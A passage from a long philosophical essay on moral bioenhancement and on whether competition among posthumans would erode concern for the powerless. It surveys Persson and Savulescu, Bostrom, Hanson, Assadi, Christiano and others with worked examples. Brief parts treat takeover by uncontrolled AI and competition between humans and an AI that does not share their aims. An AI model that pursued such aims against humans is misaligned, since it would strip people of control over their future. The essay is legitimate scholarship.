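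The example is too pessimistic in leaving out defenders. Kinder agents would be less likely to attack and might also help to stop those who did. If defences stopped 99 attempts in every 100, the 63% would fall to about 1%. Limiting dangerous capabilities to 1,000 people would reduce it to 0.01% without improving anyone's character. Partial moral improvement is therefore worth having, but on these assumptions it can't replace defences or limits on access.

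### What moral enhancement can do so far

Persson and Savulescu think education alone won't be enough. They observe that people's morals have improved far less than their technology since the time of Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates. They want researchers to look for genetic or other biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, an approach they call moral bioenhancement.

They believe this is possible in principle because both dispositions have a biological basis. They point, for example, to similarities between identical twins and to the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's claim that women generally have more empathy than men. They suggest that biomedical methods could make men in general more like the men who resemble women in empathy and aggression. But they admit the techniques are "not imminent" and will quite possibly arrive too late.

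The actual findings are modest. In the debate, Savulescu said that his doctoral student Sylvia Terbeck had found that propranolol, a common blood pressure drug, reduces unconscious racial bias. Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* cites that study and another by Terbeck's group, which found that blocking the receptors that propranolol blocks makes people's judgements less utilitarian. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether utilitarianism is true.

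Experiments have linked oxytocin with trust, but Andersson, in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, says the hormone hasn't shown promise as a moral enhancer and doubts that trust is relevant. A trusting person isn't necessarily more concerned about strangers.

Other interventions do reliably change behaviour. According to Persson and Savulescu, hormonal castration lowers the risk that paedophiles will offend by reducing their sex drive, but it needn't make them care more about children. Ritalin helps children with attention deficit disorder control their impulses, and Savulescu counts it as partly a moral enhancer because it makes some of them less violent. But self-control is also useful to people with bad aims, and can make them more dangerous.

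*Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes that brain stimulation is more likely to change some of a person's moral decisions than to improve all of them. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* describes the wider case as an extrapolation from a few studies. In 2022, Gordon and Ragonese's *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* still treated safe and effective moral enhancement as something researchers had yet to develop.

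None of this comes close to making people 10,000 times less dangerous. We also learn little from it about concern for the powerless, because scoring better on a laboratory test of bias is very different from sparing people who can't resist you.

### Reasoning and the freedom to do wrong

Harris thinks the most reliable way to make people morally better is to make them think better. He worries that the available drugs would strengthen sympathy for whoever is nearby. Someone who sees a man fall down in pain might rush to help him and forget that people out of sight are in greater need. Harris thinks a connected world needs people who can care about everyone in it, and that this takes imagination and thought.

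Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, agree that sympathy is often misdirected and that people also need sound judgement, but they point out that judgement isn't enough. Harris himself says people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. Someone may be convinced that she ought to give money to the global poor and still spend it on herself. Harris says she needs something like "stiffening the sinews". Persson and Savulescu reply that this can only mean strengthening her motivation, which is what they proposed.

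Their argument is stronger, but Harris's worry about distance remains. Powerless people are often far away, and some haven't been born. A treatment that made posthumans more tender towards their companions could leave these people no better off, or worse off if it diverted help from them.

Harris's other main objection is that people who can't choose wrongly aren't free, and that their good behaviour is no virtue. He borrows the phrase "free to fall" from *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made human beings able to stand but free to fall. Persson and Savulescu reply that if people can be free even when causes fully determine their choices, a treatment that causes better choices needn't make them less free. If freedom instead requires choices that nothing fully determines, no treatment could control those choices completely. They add that a thoroughly decent person may find cruelty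 psychologically impossible without anyone thinking of her as a robot.

*Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, another reply to Harris, accepts that people may already have the capacity to be moral, but argues that temptation often prevents them from using it and that a treatment could help them use it more.

To test how much freedom is worth, Savulescu and Persson imagined a "God Machine", a computer that reads everyone's mind and intervenes only when someone is about to commit an atrocity such as murder or torture. It changes that person's mind without their noticing. Harris compares this to slavery and says people would no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion, and that what a murderer learns isn't worth a victim's life.

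The God Machine might make people safe without making them kinder. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* distinguishes preventing bad acts from moral enhancement, which the philosopher Thomas Douglas defines as something that can be expected to give a person better motives. An intervention that only stops people from acting on bad motives may leave those motives unchanged. Posthumans under such a system might be restrained but not benevolent, in which case humans would be in danger if it failed.

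Harris's point about freedom mostly concerns what makes a life good. If he is right, making posthumans kinder might not be worth the loss of freedom, but that wouldn't show that they were less kind. A person who depended on their mercy might care very little whether that mercy counted as a virtue.

### The remedy and the science behind it

Persson and Savulescu have argued that more science is dangerous, but Fenton objected in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) that moral bioenhancement would require much more of it. Further research may give a corrupt minority the means to destroy everyone, but without it nobody will discover how to make people morally better.

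Fenton also thinks they undervalue the benefits of science. They compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which it would be "almost crazy" to enter. She replies that the gains look small only to people who already live well. Someone whose crops are failing or whose child has an incurable disease has far more to gain. She adds that doing without cleverer scientists is also risky, because they might be needed to deal with threats such as climate change.

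Persson and Savulescu want the research to continue, with some of it directed towards moral enhancement. They would rather have both kinds of enhancement than hold back cognitive enhancement, which they say would be hardly coherent if finding a moral treatment in time might depend on it. They maintain only that progress is worse in one respect while people can't handle its results, although they have also speculated that it has been worse overall since it first made Ultimate Harm possible. Their remaining disagreement with Fenton is largely about how serious the danger is and what to develop first.

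Gordon and Ragonese propose giving cognitive enhancement first, under careful regulation, to researchers working on moral enhancement. Once those researchers had found a safe and effective moral enhancement, members of the public could have cognitive enhancement if they accepted the moral kind first. The worked example helps explain the plan's appeal, since 1,000 enhanced researchers would add far less risk than ten million enhanced citizens. But somebody would have to enforce the rule everywhere, or a government that wanted cleverer weapons designers could ignore it.

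Carter and Gordon object to the distinction between cognitive and moral enhancement. In their view, cognitive enhancement aims at flourishing as a thinker, which requires wisdom as well as knowledge. They imagine a man called Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his relationships suffer and he can't make everyday decisions. He knows more facts than most people, but his intellectual life has gone badly. Most writers on wisdom also hold that a wise person can't be wicked, so anyone who aims to make people wise is already aiming to make them morally better.

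Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen emotions such as gratitude and justified anger, which on many accounts involve judgements. Being angry with someone, for example, is at least partly judging that he has done wrong. On those accounts, a treatment that improved anger would also have to improve thinking.

This is a fair criticism of the labels, but it doesn't remove the danger. A pill that doubled a bomb-maker's memory wouldn't make him wise, and he would be just as dangerous if we refused to call it a cognitive enhancement. Carter and Gordon accept that purely intellectual advances call for care. They suggest judging each proposed change by its likely effects, such as whether people would treat one another better and whether anyone would be more likely to build or use destructive technology. These are also the right questions to ask about posthumans, and neither requires us to decide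 what counts as intelligence.

### Who would choose the treatment?

Alexander Andersson argues that the plan to morally enhance people fails for the same reason that it seems desirable. If people are too morally deficient to deal with modern dangers, their policies for moral enhancement will reflect those deficiencies. People who are good enough to write sound policies don't need enhancement.

Owen Schaefer replied in a comment on Andersson's post that Persson and Savulescu need only claim that people are fallible. He argued that people who usually judge well can design a programme to prevent the rare failures that would be catastrophic. He added that Andersson's objection would apply equally to moral education, since imperfect parents and teachers provide it. Andersson accepted the comparison but thought education was less risky, partly because anyone can stop listening to a lecture.

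Schaefer's reply is convincing if a single well-meaning government controls the technology, but less so if many rivals control it and disagree about what would be an improvement. Another commenter suggested that moral enhancement might spread without compulsion, because patients would prefer enhanced doctors, banks enhanced clerks, and voters enhanced politicians. But someone else replied that an employer might want loyalty and voters might want a patriot. A general could use moral enhancement to strengthen fellow feeling among his own troops, which wouldn't necessarily benefit civilians on the other side.

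*Better living through chemistry* objects that whoever controlled such treatments would hold power over the people who received them, even without using it. The paper also argues that people are much more likely to misuse technology that shapes behaviour than to use it well. That seems plausible for governments that already use drugs and surveillance against their critics, though a democracy might do better.

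It is hard to say who Gray's "we" are here, but he goes too far when he concludes that nobody can direct what happens. Many governments, some of them bitter enemies, eradicated smallpox without being a single agent called humanity. Each did its part because every country gained. They might find it harder to agree on making posthumans gentle, since a state that complied would have reason to fear a neighbour that cheated. Even after smallpox was eradicated, the United States and Russia kept stores of the virus.

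## The case that competition will decide, whatever agents intend

Competition among posthumans could lead them to treat the weak in ways that few of them want, and several writers think this pressure would matter more than anyone's character.

Suppose ten shipping firms, all run by posthumans, compete for the same cargo. Machines now sail the ships, but one firm still supports its former human sailors because its owners are fond of them. Another firm's owners enjoy tormenting their former sailors and pay guards to do it. The other eight spend nothing on sailors, so they can charge less and build more ships, and eventually they carry all the cargo. Someone who studied all the owners carefully at the start would have learned very little about how the trade would end up treating sailors.

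On this view, we should expect agents to behave in whatever way helps them survive and grow, whether that is kind or brutal. Cruelty for its own sake wastes resources, so competition tends to remove it. But the powerless can give nothing back to those who help them, so concern for them can last only if it takes very few resources, brings some advantage from elsewhere, or belongs to agents who face little competition. If the eight firms wanted the land under the old sailors' houses for a dock, they would have a reason to take it.

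### Why past progress is weak evidence

Bostrom (2004) begins *The Future of Human Evolution* by attacking what he calls the Panglossian view, after Voltaire's philosopher who thought everything was for the best. On this view, we can trust developments to keep going in a good direction because evolution has produced minds, language and reason, and technology has lately given billions of people better lives.

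Bostrom objects that the record of progress may be luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before anything evolves that can wonder how it got there. Everyone who does wonder lives on one of the remaining planets and looks back on an unbroken run of success, just as they would if life nearly always flourished. Since we should expect to see such a record on either hypothesis, our existence is little evidence of how likely progress was. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Bostrom allows that the details of evolutionary history might still be informative if someone examined them with this effect in mind.

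He also objects that progress could have been nearly inevitable so far and still go wrong later. He sets aside sudden disasters and asks how a world could keep getting richer and more complex while everything worth having in it disappeared. He thinks we have no strong reason either to expect this or to rule it out.

### Two worlds not worth having

Bostrom's first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, starts with people who upload themselves and make many copies. Engineers learn to separate parts of an uploaded mind, such as its skill at arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that fit a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more. An upload has little reason to do its own arithmetic or language processing when it can rent better versions, and eventually it has little reason to make its own life decisions. Some uploads still like to do these things themselves,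 as some people like growing vegetables, but they are less efficient and are slowly outcompeted.

The result could be a busy world without conscious minds, an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, who calls it an uninhabited society. We don't usually suppose that a multinational corporation feels anything beyond what its staff feel, and a vast colony of rented modules might not feel anything either. Bostrom wouldn't mind machines replacing biological humans if the machines were conscious.

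The scenario assumes that minds can easily be split into separate modules. But an arithmetic module might work well only with the language module it developed alongside, in which case a mind roughly like ours might be the most efficient design. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no good reason to count on it, because human minds may be the best design only within the limits of human brains. The scenario also assumes that a mind could work just as well without consciousness, and no one knows whether that is true.

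In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious. People enjoy jokes, sex, music and friendship because such tastes helped our ancestors succeed. If future success depends instead on unbroken drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure", workers who want nothing else will replace those who take evenings off. Bostrom lists friendship and parenting among the pleasures at risk, and helping strangers would presumably be at risk too. Such workers needn't wish humans any harm, but they wouldn't stop working to help them.

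### Why the present may mislead us

Hardly any men donate to sperm banks as often as they can, though doing so would give them more descendants. Bostrom infers that people are out of evolutionary equilibrium, because our desires suited a world without contraception, where sex reliably led to children. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, he would expect people to evolve a direct wish for offspring or a dislike of birth control. Groups whose customs favour large families might spread sooner. A 1953 study found that the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman.

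Robin Hanson makes a similar point about beliefs as well as desires. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), he says that our distant ancestors had plenty of illusions but seldom suffered much for them, because their behaviour usually suited the world they lived in. He thinks our descendants will remember us for "consequential delusions", meaning false beliefs and non-adaptive values that change what people do. Ten years later, in *Dreamtime Social Games*, he attributed these delusions to wealth, which lets people be wrong without suffering much for it.

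Concern for the powerless may depend on our being rich. It could still be worth having, even if it doesn't help us survive or reproduce. But if Hanson is right, the generosity of rich societies today is weak evidence of how their successors would behave if they became poor.

Uploads might become poor because they could reproduce so quickly. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. It has done so for about two centuries, partly because a couple can have only about one child a year and the child takes some fifteen years to mature. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy could start work at once. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads might double within days.

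In a made-up example, the economy doubles every year, far faster than any economy grows now, and the number of uploads doubles every week. After ten weeks the economy has grown by about 14% and the population has multiplied by 1,024, so average income is about one nine-hundredth of what it was. Copying slows only when uploads can barely pay for the computers they run on. Settling other stars wouldn't help for long. Bostrom notes that even colonists moving at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed, and exponential growth eventually overtakes that. A government that promised every copy a minimum income would go bankrupt unless it also limited copying.

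Kindness is very hard to keep up at subsistence. An upload who earns just enough to keep running can help a stranger only by giving away what she needs herself, and uploads who do this often will soon be fewer in number.

### Would competition keep play alive?

Some waste survives competition. A peacock's tail is a burden, and biologists explain it as a signal that is hard to fake because only a fit bird can bear it. People dance, tell jokes and throw parties partly for the same reason. Posthumans might keep poetry, and perhaps conscious minds, as ways of showing off. They might also show off by being generous, though Bostrom doesn't discuss that.

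He has several doubts about this. Much display in nature exists to attract mates, and uploads wouldn't need mates. They would also have less wasteful ways to prove their worth. A bank deciding on a loan already looks at the applicant's financial statements, not at how expensive his watch is, and future auditors might inspect a mind directly. Some displays also benefit nobody. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of their own wealth.

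Direct inspection might give some kinds of good character a competitive advantage. If an auditor could certify that an agent was honest, other agents would prefer to do business with her. But they would be rewarding honesty towards themselves, and would have much less reason to reward gentleness towards people outside the deal.

### The race into space

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that selection would make spacefaring civilisations peaceful. They reasoned that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves soon after inventing weapons capable of it, so only those whose members lived in "mutual respect" would last long enough to settle the galaxy. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, quotes them as an example of relying on intuition about how societies work, and offers an economic model instead.

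In his model, colonists land at a star system, grow, and launch "seeds" towards other systems. Most seeds perish on the way. Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches, and A the number it has to launch for one to survive on average. Each colony at the front, where nearly every system is still unoccupied, then leaves N/A successors on average. Suppose A is 1,000 and colonies at the front wait until they can launch 2,000 seeds, so each leaves two successors. A colony that launched sooner, with 1,000 seeds, would still replace itself, and its descendants would reach the empty systems first. Whenever colonies leave more than one successor each, they can spread faster by launching sooner with fewer seeds. The front is therefore stable only when N/A equals 1, and it then moves as fast as it can with colonies still replacing themselves.

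Colonists who pause to build a lasting civilisation fall behind, so the ones at the front are those who kept moving, whether or not they are greedy by nature. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves thick trunks mostly untouched. Stragglers who kept their ancestors' preferences would hurry to catch up. Colonists might skip a few systems altogether, and weaker beings could survive in one of those for a very long time.

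The model assumes that colonists differ in their values and are free to act on them, that nobody can enforce property rights in empty systems, and that the process goes on long enough for selection to work. *Space races*, a report on how to settle the universe quickly, notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and therefore pass through many generations. If colonists could send probes straight to distant galaxies, selection would have fewer generations to work with. Hanson (2008) later wrote that some of our descendants might gleefully plunder their surroundings while others disturbed them as little as possible, and that the mix would depend on how strongly they coordinated.

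### When each cohort outdoes the last

Biological posthumans couldn't copy themselves in an instant, but newer ones might still surpass older ones. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, supposes that enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so that a five-year-old version looks clumsy and a ten-year-old one may not work at all. People can't replace genetic changes made when they were embryos, and they may be unable to replace an implant if the brain can only learn to use one in early childhood. Each cohort would then grow up with powers that the one before could never acquire.

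Sparrow calls this an "enhanced rat race". He estimates that people now spend 20 or 30 years at their peak relative to others. In the society he describes, they would have only two or three years, in their early twenties, and would have to work furiously to prepare for the long decline afterwards. If they lived longer, they would spend more years obsolete. Some people could even end up worse off than if they had never been enhanced. For example, someone whose implant gave him direct access to the internet might never learn to read, and could then lose that access if the manufacturer went out of business.

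This can happen even if nobody wants to beat anyone else. A woman might choose a better memory purely because she would enjoy it, and still lose her job to somebody born five years later with a better enhancement. It is rational for each person to take the enhancement if it is available, but it can also be rational for all of them to wish that nobody could have it.

The race would be less harsh if each new cohort looked after the older ones. Sparrow thinks that unlikely. Technology has made much of the world richer, but rich Californians do little to help poor people in sub-Saharan Africa, who die far younger. He doubts that moral enhancement would solve the problem, partly because people who took it might lose out to those who hadn't, as Pearce noted about oxytocin. Sparrow adds that a morally improved cohort might have good reason to exclude its elders. Just as adults can't enjoy bridge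 with a small child as the fourth player, people who trust one another completely may be unable to cooperate in the same way with someone less reliable. That seems a fair reason to leave the elders out of some joint projects, but it doesn't justify letting them go hungry.

The argument depends on the speed of progress. If improvements took decades, becoming obsolete would be much like growing old, and it wouldn't happen at all if people could update their enhancements. Sparrow also thinks a society could decide to stay out of the race, since governments choose which research to fund and license the surgeons who would fit the implants. He denies that useful technologies arrive whether or not people want them, because societies have often failed to develop things their science made possible. This is convincing for a country considered alone, but holding back would be much harder for one whose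 rivals kept enhancing their engineers and soldiers.

### Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they stay conscious and still enjoy life for its own sake. Their rivals might drive them to extinction. They might also survive in the same numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing. He counts that as a disaster too, because the rest of the wealth would go to agents that used it only to grow.

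A government could try to stop purely competitive agents from appearing. Uploads could check each copy against the original to prevent random mutation. But minds also change as they learn, and combinations of modules may have unforeseen effects, so complete prevention might require banning all experimentation. It would also be too late, since some people alive now would gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure to do it.

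Bostrom therefore prefers to change the economic incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. He doesn't trust the market to protect these minds, because more productive agents might rob them or lobby for unfair laws, and the minds' own values might drift over generations. Many people might also want such minds to exist in the far future but leave others to pay for them.

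However, a country that taxed its most productive activities would fall behind one that didn't, and selection would start again between countries. A government that expected this might drop the subsidies straight away. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution, because it would have no outside rivals. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a widely shared moral code that enforced itself.

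He considers whether eudaemonic agents could secure their safety by fighting. They might join a coalition with more efficient agents. If that coalition won and its members could bind themselves permanently, its eudaemonic members would remain safe. But the winning coalition would itself be a singleton, and its members would have fought a war to create it.

Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton might turn out to be a permanent, global oppressive regime. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that such a regime could be hard to remove because its elites would see no freer country whose example might influence them. They could also let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. A singleton would have no rivals to punish generosity or cruelty, so its treatment of the weak would depend on what its rulers wanted and how unchecked power changed them.

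### Farming, which nobody chose

Assadi's idea of an evolutionary future is broader than Bostrom's scenarios. It covers futures in which competition makes the world persistently and significantly different from what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand, whether or not the result is worse. It excludes compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied and competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election.

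Assadi's precedent is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so farming societies had more people and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called farming humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi argues that it wasn't a mistake, because humanity never chose it.

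Competition could permanently determine the future in two ways. If technology stops advancing, the practices that work best at that point may stay dominant indefinitely. Or competition may change what people care about, so that even if they later take control of events, they act on values their ancestors would have rejected.

Three things might each prevent this:

- **A world government** could forbid practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Political units have grown from bands to superpowers, though no state has ever ruled the world. One might form by agreement or by conquest. Britain went from about 1% of world output to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and Assadi suggests that a similar leap could take a country from 15% to 95%.
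- **Strong multilateral coordination** could do the same without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited their licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, and they enforced the rules themselves.
- **Strong defensive advantage** would let a group ignore its competitors. Some Andaman Islanders still live by hunting and gathering, and for most of history no farmer could reach their islands. Hanson's 2008 chapter suggests something similar in space, where even a moderately developed colony could defend itself for much less than it would cost to take it over.

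Coordination is the hardest of these to assess. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed land accordingly. The favoured country is now stronger and may demand more, and nothing binds it to the deal. Reliable lie detectors might help, and so might large deposits that a country forfeits if it cheats. But technology also helps cheats. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to hide a cheat in honest-looking software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The winning program would accept an object containing a tiny amount of nuclear material as a real warhead.

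### Putting a lower bound on the chance

Assadi turns the three conditions into a method for estimating the probability of an evolutionary future. He assumes that one is inevitable if all three conditions fail, so it must be at least as likely as their joint failure:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

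He gives no estimates of his own, so these figures are invented. If the three chances are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the bound is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. It is a lower bound because a world government might not use its power, or might collapse, so an evolutionary future could still happen even when one of the conditions holds. The figures also assume that humanity survives and keeps control. A 20% chance of extinction or takeover by uncontrolled AI first would lower the bound to 0.12.

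To get the bound below 1%, a person would have to put each chance of failure at about 0.2 or be extremely confident about at least one of them. Assadi aims to show how much confidence someone needs to dismiss the possibility, and the method does that well.

It is less useful for producing an estimate, because the result depends on what "strong" means. If it means strong enough to stop competition from shaping the future, the inevitability assumption is close to true by definition, but nobody knows how to estimate the chances. If it means something we could recognise in advance, such as a treaty with inspectors, the chances are easier to estimate, but the assumption is more doubtful. If an evolutionary future had only a 60% chance of following when all three conditions fail, those cases would contribute 0.09 instead of 0.15. The assumption would also fail if agents with good values could adopt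 their rivals' strategies at no loss.

### Waste that survives, and unchosen futures that might be good

People still do many things that seem to put them at a competitive disadvantage. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer and would give them more energy without the harm to health from pollution. Constitutions and religions have kept features for centuries that don't obviously help anyone compete. If competition were as powerful as Bostrom and Hanson suggest, we might expect it to have removed such things by now.

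Assadi takes this seriously but thinks modern conditions may not last. People are now rich enough to survive bad choices, and technology changes too fast for selection to favour the institutions that suit any one stage of it. Both conditions could end if growth reached a limit. His reply shows that the present is a poor guide to the future, but not when competitive pressure would return. A few centuries of weak competition might be long enough for people to establish one of the three safeguards.

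A future that nobody chose might still be good. Competition produced much of what people now value, and Assadi says writers on the future disagree about how good or bad life in an evolutionary future would be. He argues only that success in competition and goodness are different properties, and that there is no reason to expect them to match perfectly. If the best possible future is far better than a merely good one, even a small mismatch could lose most of the possible value.

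Most people alive today are richer, healthier and longer-lived than nearly everyone before them, partly because of farming, which the first farmers' neighbours had good reason to refuse. Someone who judged farming by its first few thousand years would have missed these benefits. But the hunter-gatherers who died when farmers took their land never shared in them.

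## The case that altruists can hold their own in competition

The shipping firm that supported its old sailors lost because it paid for them while its rivals were building ships. Its owners could have built ships too, and looked after the sailors once they had won the trade. In 2013 Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, made the general argument that anyone who cares what the future is like has reason to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers, whatever they want the future to contain. Suppose one woman hopes to fill the universe with happy people, and her neighbour hopes to fill it with copies of himself. If she used all her resources to make people happy, he would take the rest of the universe, so she will expand as fast as he does or join others to stop him. If both plan well, natural selection won't favour him over her.

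Christiano offers two explanations for why selfishness has done well in the past. One is that animals rarely work backwards from a distant goal. They follow drives that bring results soon, so the animals that multiply are the ones with drives to eat, fight and mate. He sees something similar in organisations. Those that value growth for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that would grow to serve a mission find it hard to do so without compromising it.

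The other explanation is that people can't pass on their values reliably. Children are "very lossy copies" of their parents. A foundation can expand only by hiring, and its new staff slowly pull it back towards what people in general care about. An altruist might therefore plan well for the distant future and still leave her fortune to people who don't share her aims. Agents who could choose their successors' characters, or copy themselves, would pass on their values much more reliably.

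Ted Chu (2014) has a different reason for thinking old patterns won't continue. In *How can we Prevent Transhumans’ Violent Behavior Toward Humans?*, he says designs with exactly our instincts are "unlikely to be successful" in a posthuman world. He thinks the instinct to kill removes rivals for food and mates in a shared space. He expects posthumans to have little reason to fight us, since species compete most when they need the same things and posthumans could live in deserts, oceans or outer space. But posthumans anywhere would still need energy and materials, and might want ours. They might also lose our kinder instincts along with the murderous ones. Chu himself says beings as far beyond us as we are beyond ants may not share our ideas of love or justice.

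### Patience without kindness

Christiano thinks selection among good planners would favour patience. Patient investors end up richer, people who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and politicians who care about the next century will work to shape it. In a thousand years, he says, the most influential people will be those who care today about what happens then. People's wishes for their own near future will lose influence, and he expects the wishes that remain to resemble the moral views people now profess. His median expectation is that the future will be much more altruistic than the present. He admits that his picture of people's long-term wishes comes mostly from academics and intellectuals.

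The weakest step in the argument is from patience to altruism. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, points out that an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason as any altruist to care about events millions of years away. Selfish people are impatient largely because they will die, and posthumans may not. Tomasik also doubts that planning a million years ahead would help anyone displace corporations and rich families that already plan well over shorter periods.

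He accepts that far-sighted altruists may stay competitive, but he expects altruism to remain a minority value. He thinks reciprocity among the powerful will probably increase, because it helps those who practise it. He is unsure whether compassion for animals and other powerless beings will last, since much of it now comes from emotions that competition might eliminate. His best guess is that the future mix of egoists and altruists will resemble that of today's elites, though he offers this cautiously because he distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change. But today's elites rose to the top under conditions of short lives and unreliable inheritance, which Christiano expects to end.

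Some patient people are much worse than egoists. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, notes that Nazis, Maoists and religious fanatics have also cared strongly about the future. The paper models how groups of people with different values grow, using the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share rises when the group spreads faster than average.

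Suppose far-sighted altruists start as 1% of the population and everyone else cares only about the short term. If the altruists spread at a rate of 1.5 a year and the others at 1, the altruists reach 10% within five years and 60% within ten. If there is also a group of fanatics who start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, the altruists' share rises to just over 20% and then falls. The fanatics overtake the altruists in less than six years and eventually make up nearly the whole population.

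These rates are invented, and Crawford thinks it implausible that one fanatical group would spread faster than altruists forever. In another version, altruists start at 5% and ten fanatical groups at 9.5% each. At every moment one fanatical group is spreading faster than the altruists, but it soon declines and another takes its place. The altruists can still come to outnumber the fanatics because they grow steadily. A group's average over a long period matters more than its best years, and nobody knows what those averages will be. Fanatics are more willing to seize power by force, and they recruit well when people are frightened. Altruists may be better informed and easier to make deals with. Crawford concludes that we are in "deep uncertainty", with no principled way to put precise probabilities on how good the future will be.

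### What it costs to help now

Even an altruist who faces no fanatics has to decide when to help. Suppose three agents start with equal resources, and each earns 5% a year on what it holds. The spender spends 3% of its holdings each year on its own comforts. The patient altruist gives away 1% each year to people who can't help it in return. The grower wants only to grow and spends nothing.

| Agent | Yearly growth after spending | Holdings after 500 years (start = 1) | Share of the total |
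|---|---|---|---|
| Spender | 2% | about 20,000 | about 0.00005% |
| Patient altruist | 4% | about 330 million | about 0.8% |
| Grower | 5% | about 39 billion | about 99.2% |

The altruist ends with about 16,000 times as much as the spender, which is the advantage of patience that Christiano describes. But the grower ends with about 120 times as much as the altruist, only because the altruist gave away 1% a year.

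Kindness handicaps her much more if she loses resources to it every year than if she loses them only once. If she began with a tenth of the grower's resources and gave nothing away, she would still have a tenth as much after 500 years. If they began equal and she gave away 1% a year, she would have a tenth as much after about 240 years and a hundredth after about 480.

An altruist could keep up with a selfish rival focused on growth by giving nothing until their 500-year race was over. This may be a good way to bring about a kind future, but everyone who needed her help during the race would go without it, and to them she would be no different from an egoist.

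On the other hand, the altruist who gives ends up hundreds of millions of times richer than she started. If nobody can take her wealth, she can do far more good than she could have at first. Christiano thinks that altruists with only 1% of the world's resources might produce most of its value, judged by their own standards, because selfish people have little reason to create large, happy populations. This is somewhat reassuring about the total amount of good, but less so for anyone who has to live in the 99% that altruists don't control.

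### Copying the winner

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) concerns competition between humans and an AI that doesn't share their aims. The assumption is that whatever the AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", which they could later use for whatever they wanted.

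The name comes from a proof about certain board games. Suppose the player who moves second had a winning strategy. Her opponent could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, so both would win, which is impossible. The proof requires that the players have the same options and that an extra move is never a disadvantage. The wider argument also requires the agents to have roughly the same options.

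Christiano drew on Jessica Taylor's post *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which deals with games in which the players share a fixed prize and nobody has a special position. Suppose altruists make up nine-tenths of the players and a rival team the remaining tenth. If the altruists know what the rivals will do, they can split into nine teams of the same size, each copying the rivals' strategy. By symmetry, each of the ten teams can expect a tenth of the prize, so the altruists together can expect nine-tenths.

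A minority has no such guarantee. Suppose every player picks one of 1,000 options, and those who pick the most popular one divide the prize. A majority can secretly agree on a random option and always win. Everyone else has to guess, so a minority of 49% can expect at most 0.1% of the prize. Most real contests are less harsh, and a small country can prosper next to a large one. But if altruists are a minority, as Tomasik expects, copying what the majority does will work only if small groups can keep what they have.

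Wei Dai raised another difficulty in the comments on Christiano's post, arguing that people can't copy a strategy they are unable to understand and that their AI assistants might do badly by respecting their mistakes. He thought it unjustified to assume by default that copying would succeed. Christiano had suggested that people who cared less about the long term than their rivals might suffer only a "one-time" disadvantage. Dai replied that even this could lose much of the future's potential value. Christiano agreed that people might make bad choices, such as handing their resources to an AI with the wrong aims because it seemed a good idea at the time.

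Dai's objection is strong when ordinary humans face posthumans, since the weaker side may not recognise the strategy that is defeating it. It is weaker when kind posthumans face unkind ones of equal ability. Ordinary humans might then be safe without having to defend themselves, if some of the posthumans protected them.

### Rivals who don't want a deal

The guard example comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argued in 2025 that people often confuse two reasons why good agents might lose. One is a negative-sum race, which leaves every competitor worse off than some available alternative. For example, two countries that fear each other may both build huge arsenals, though both would rather have small ones and spend the money on something else. The solution is coordination, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about it because all the competitors want the race to stop and better technology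 may help them keep their promises.

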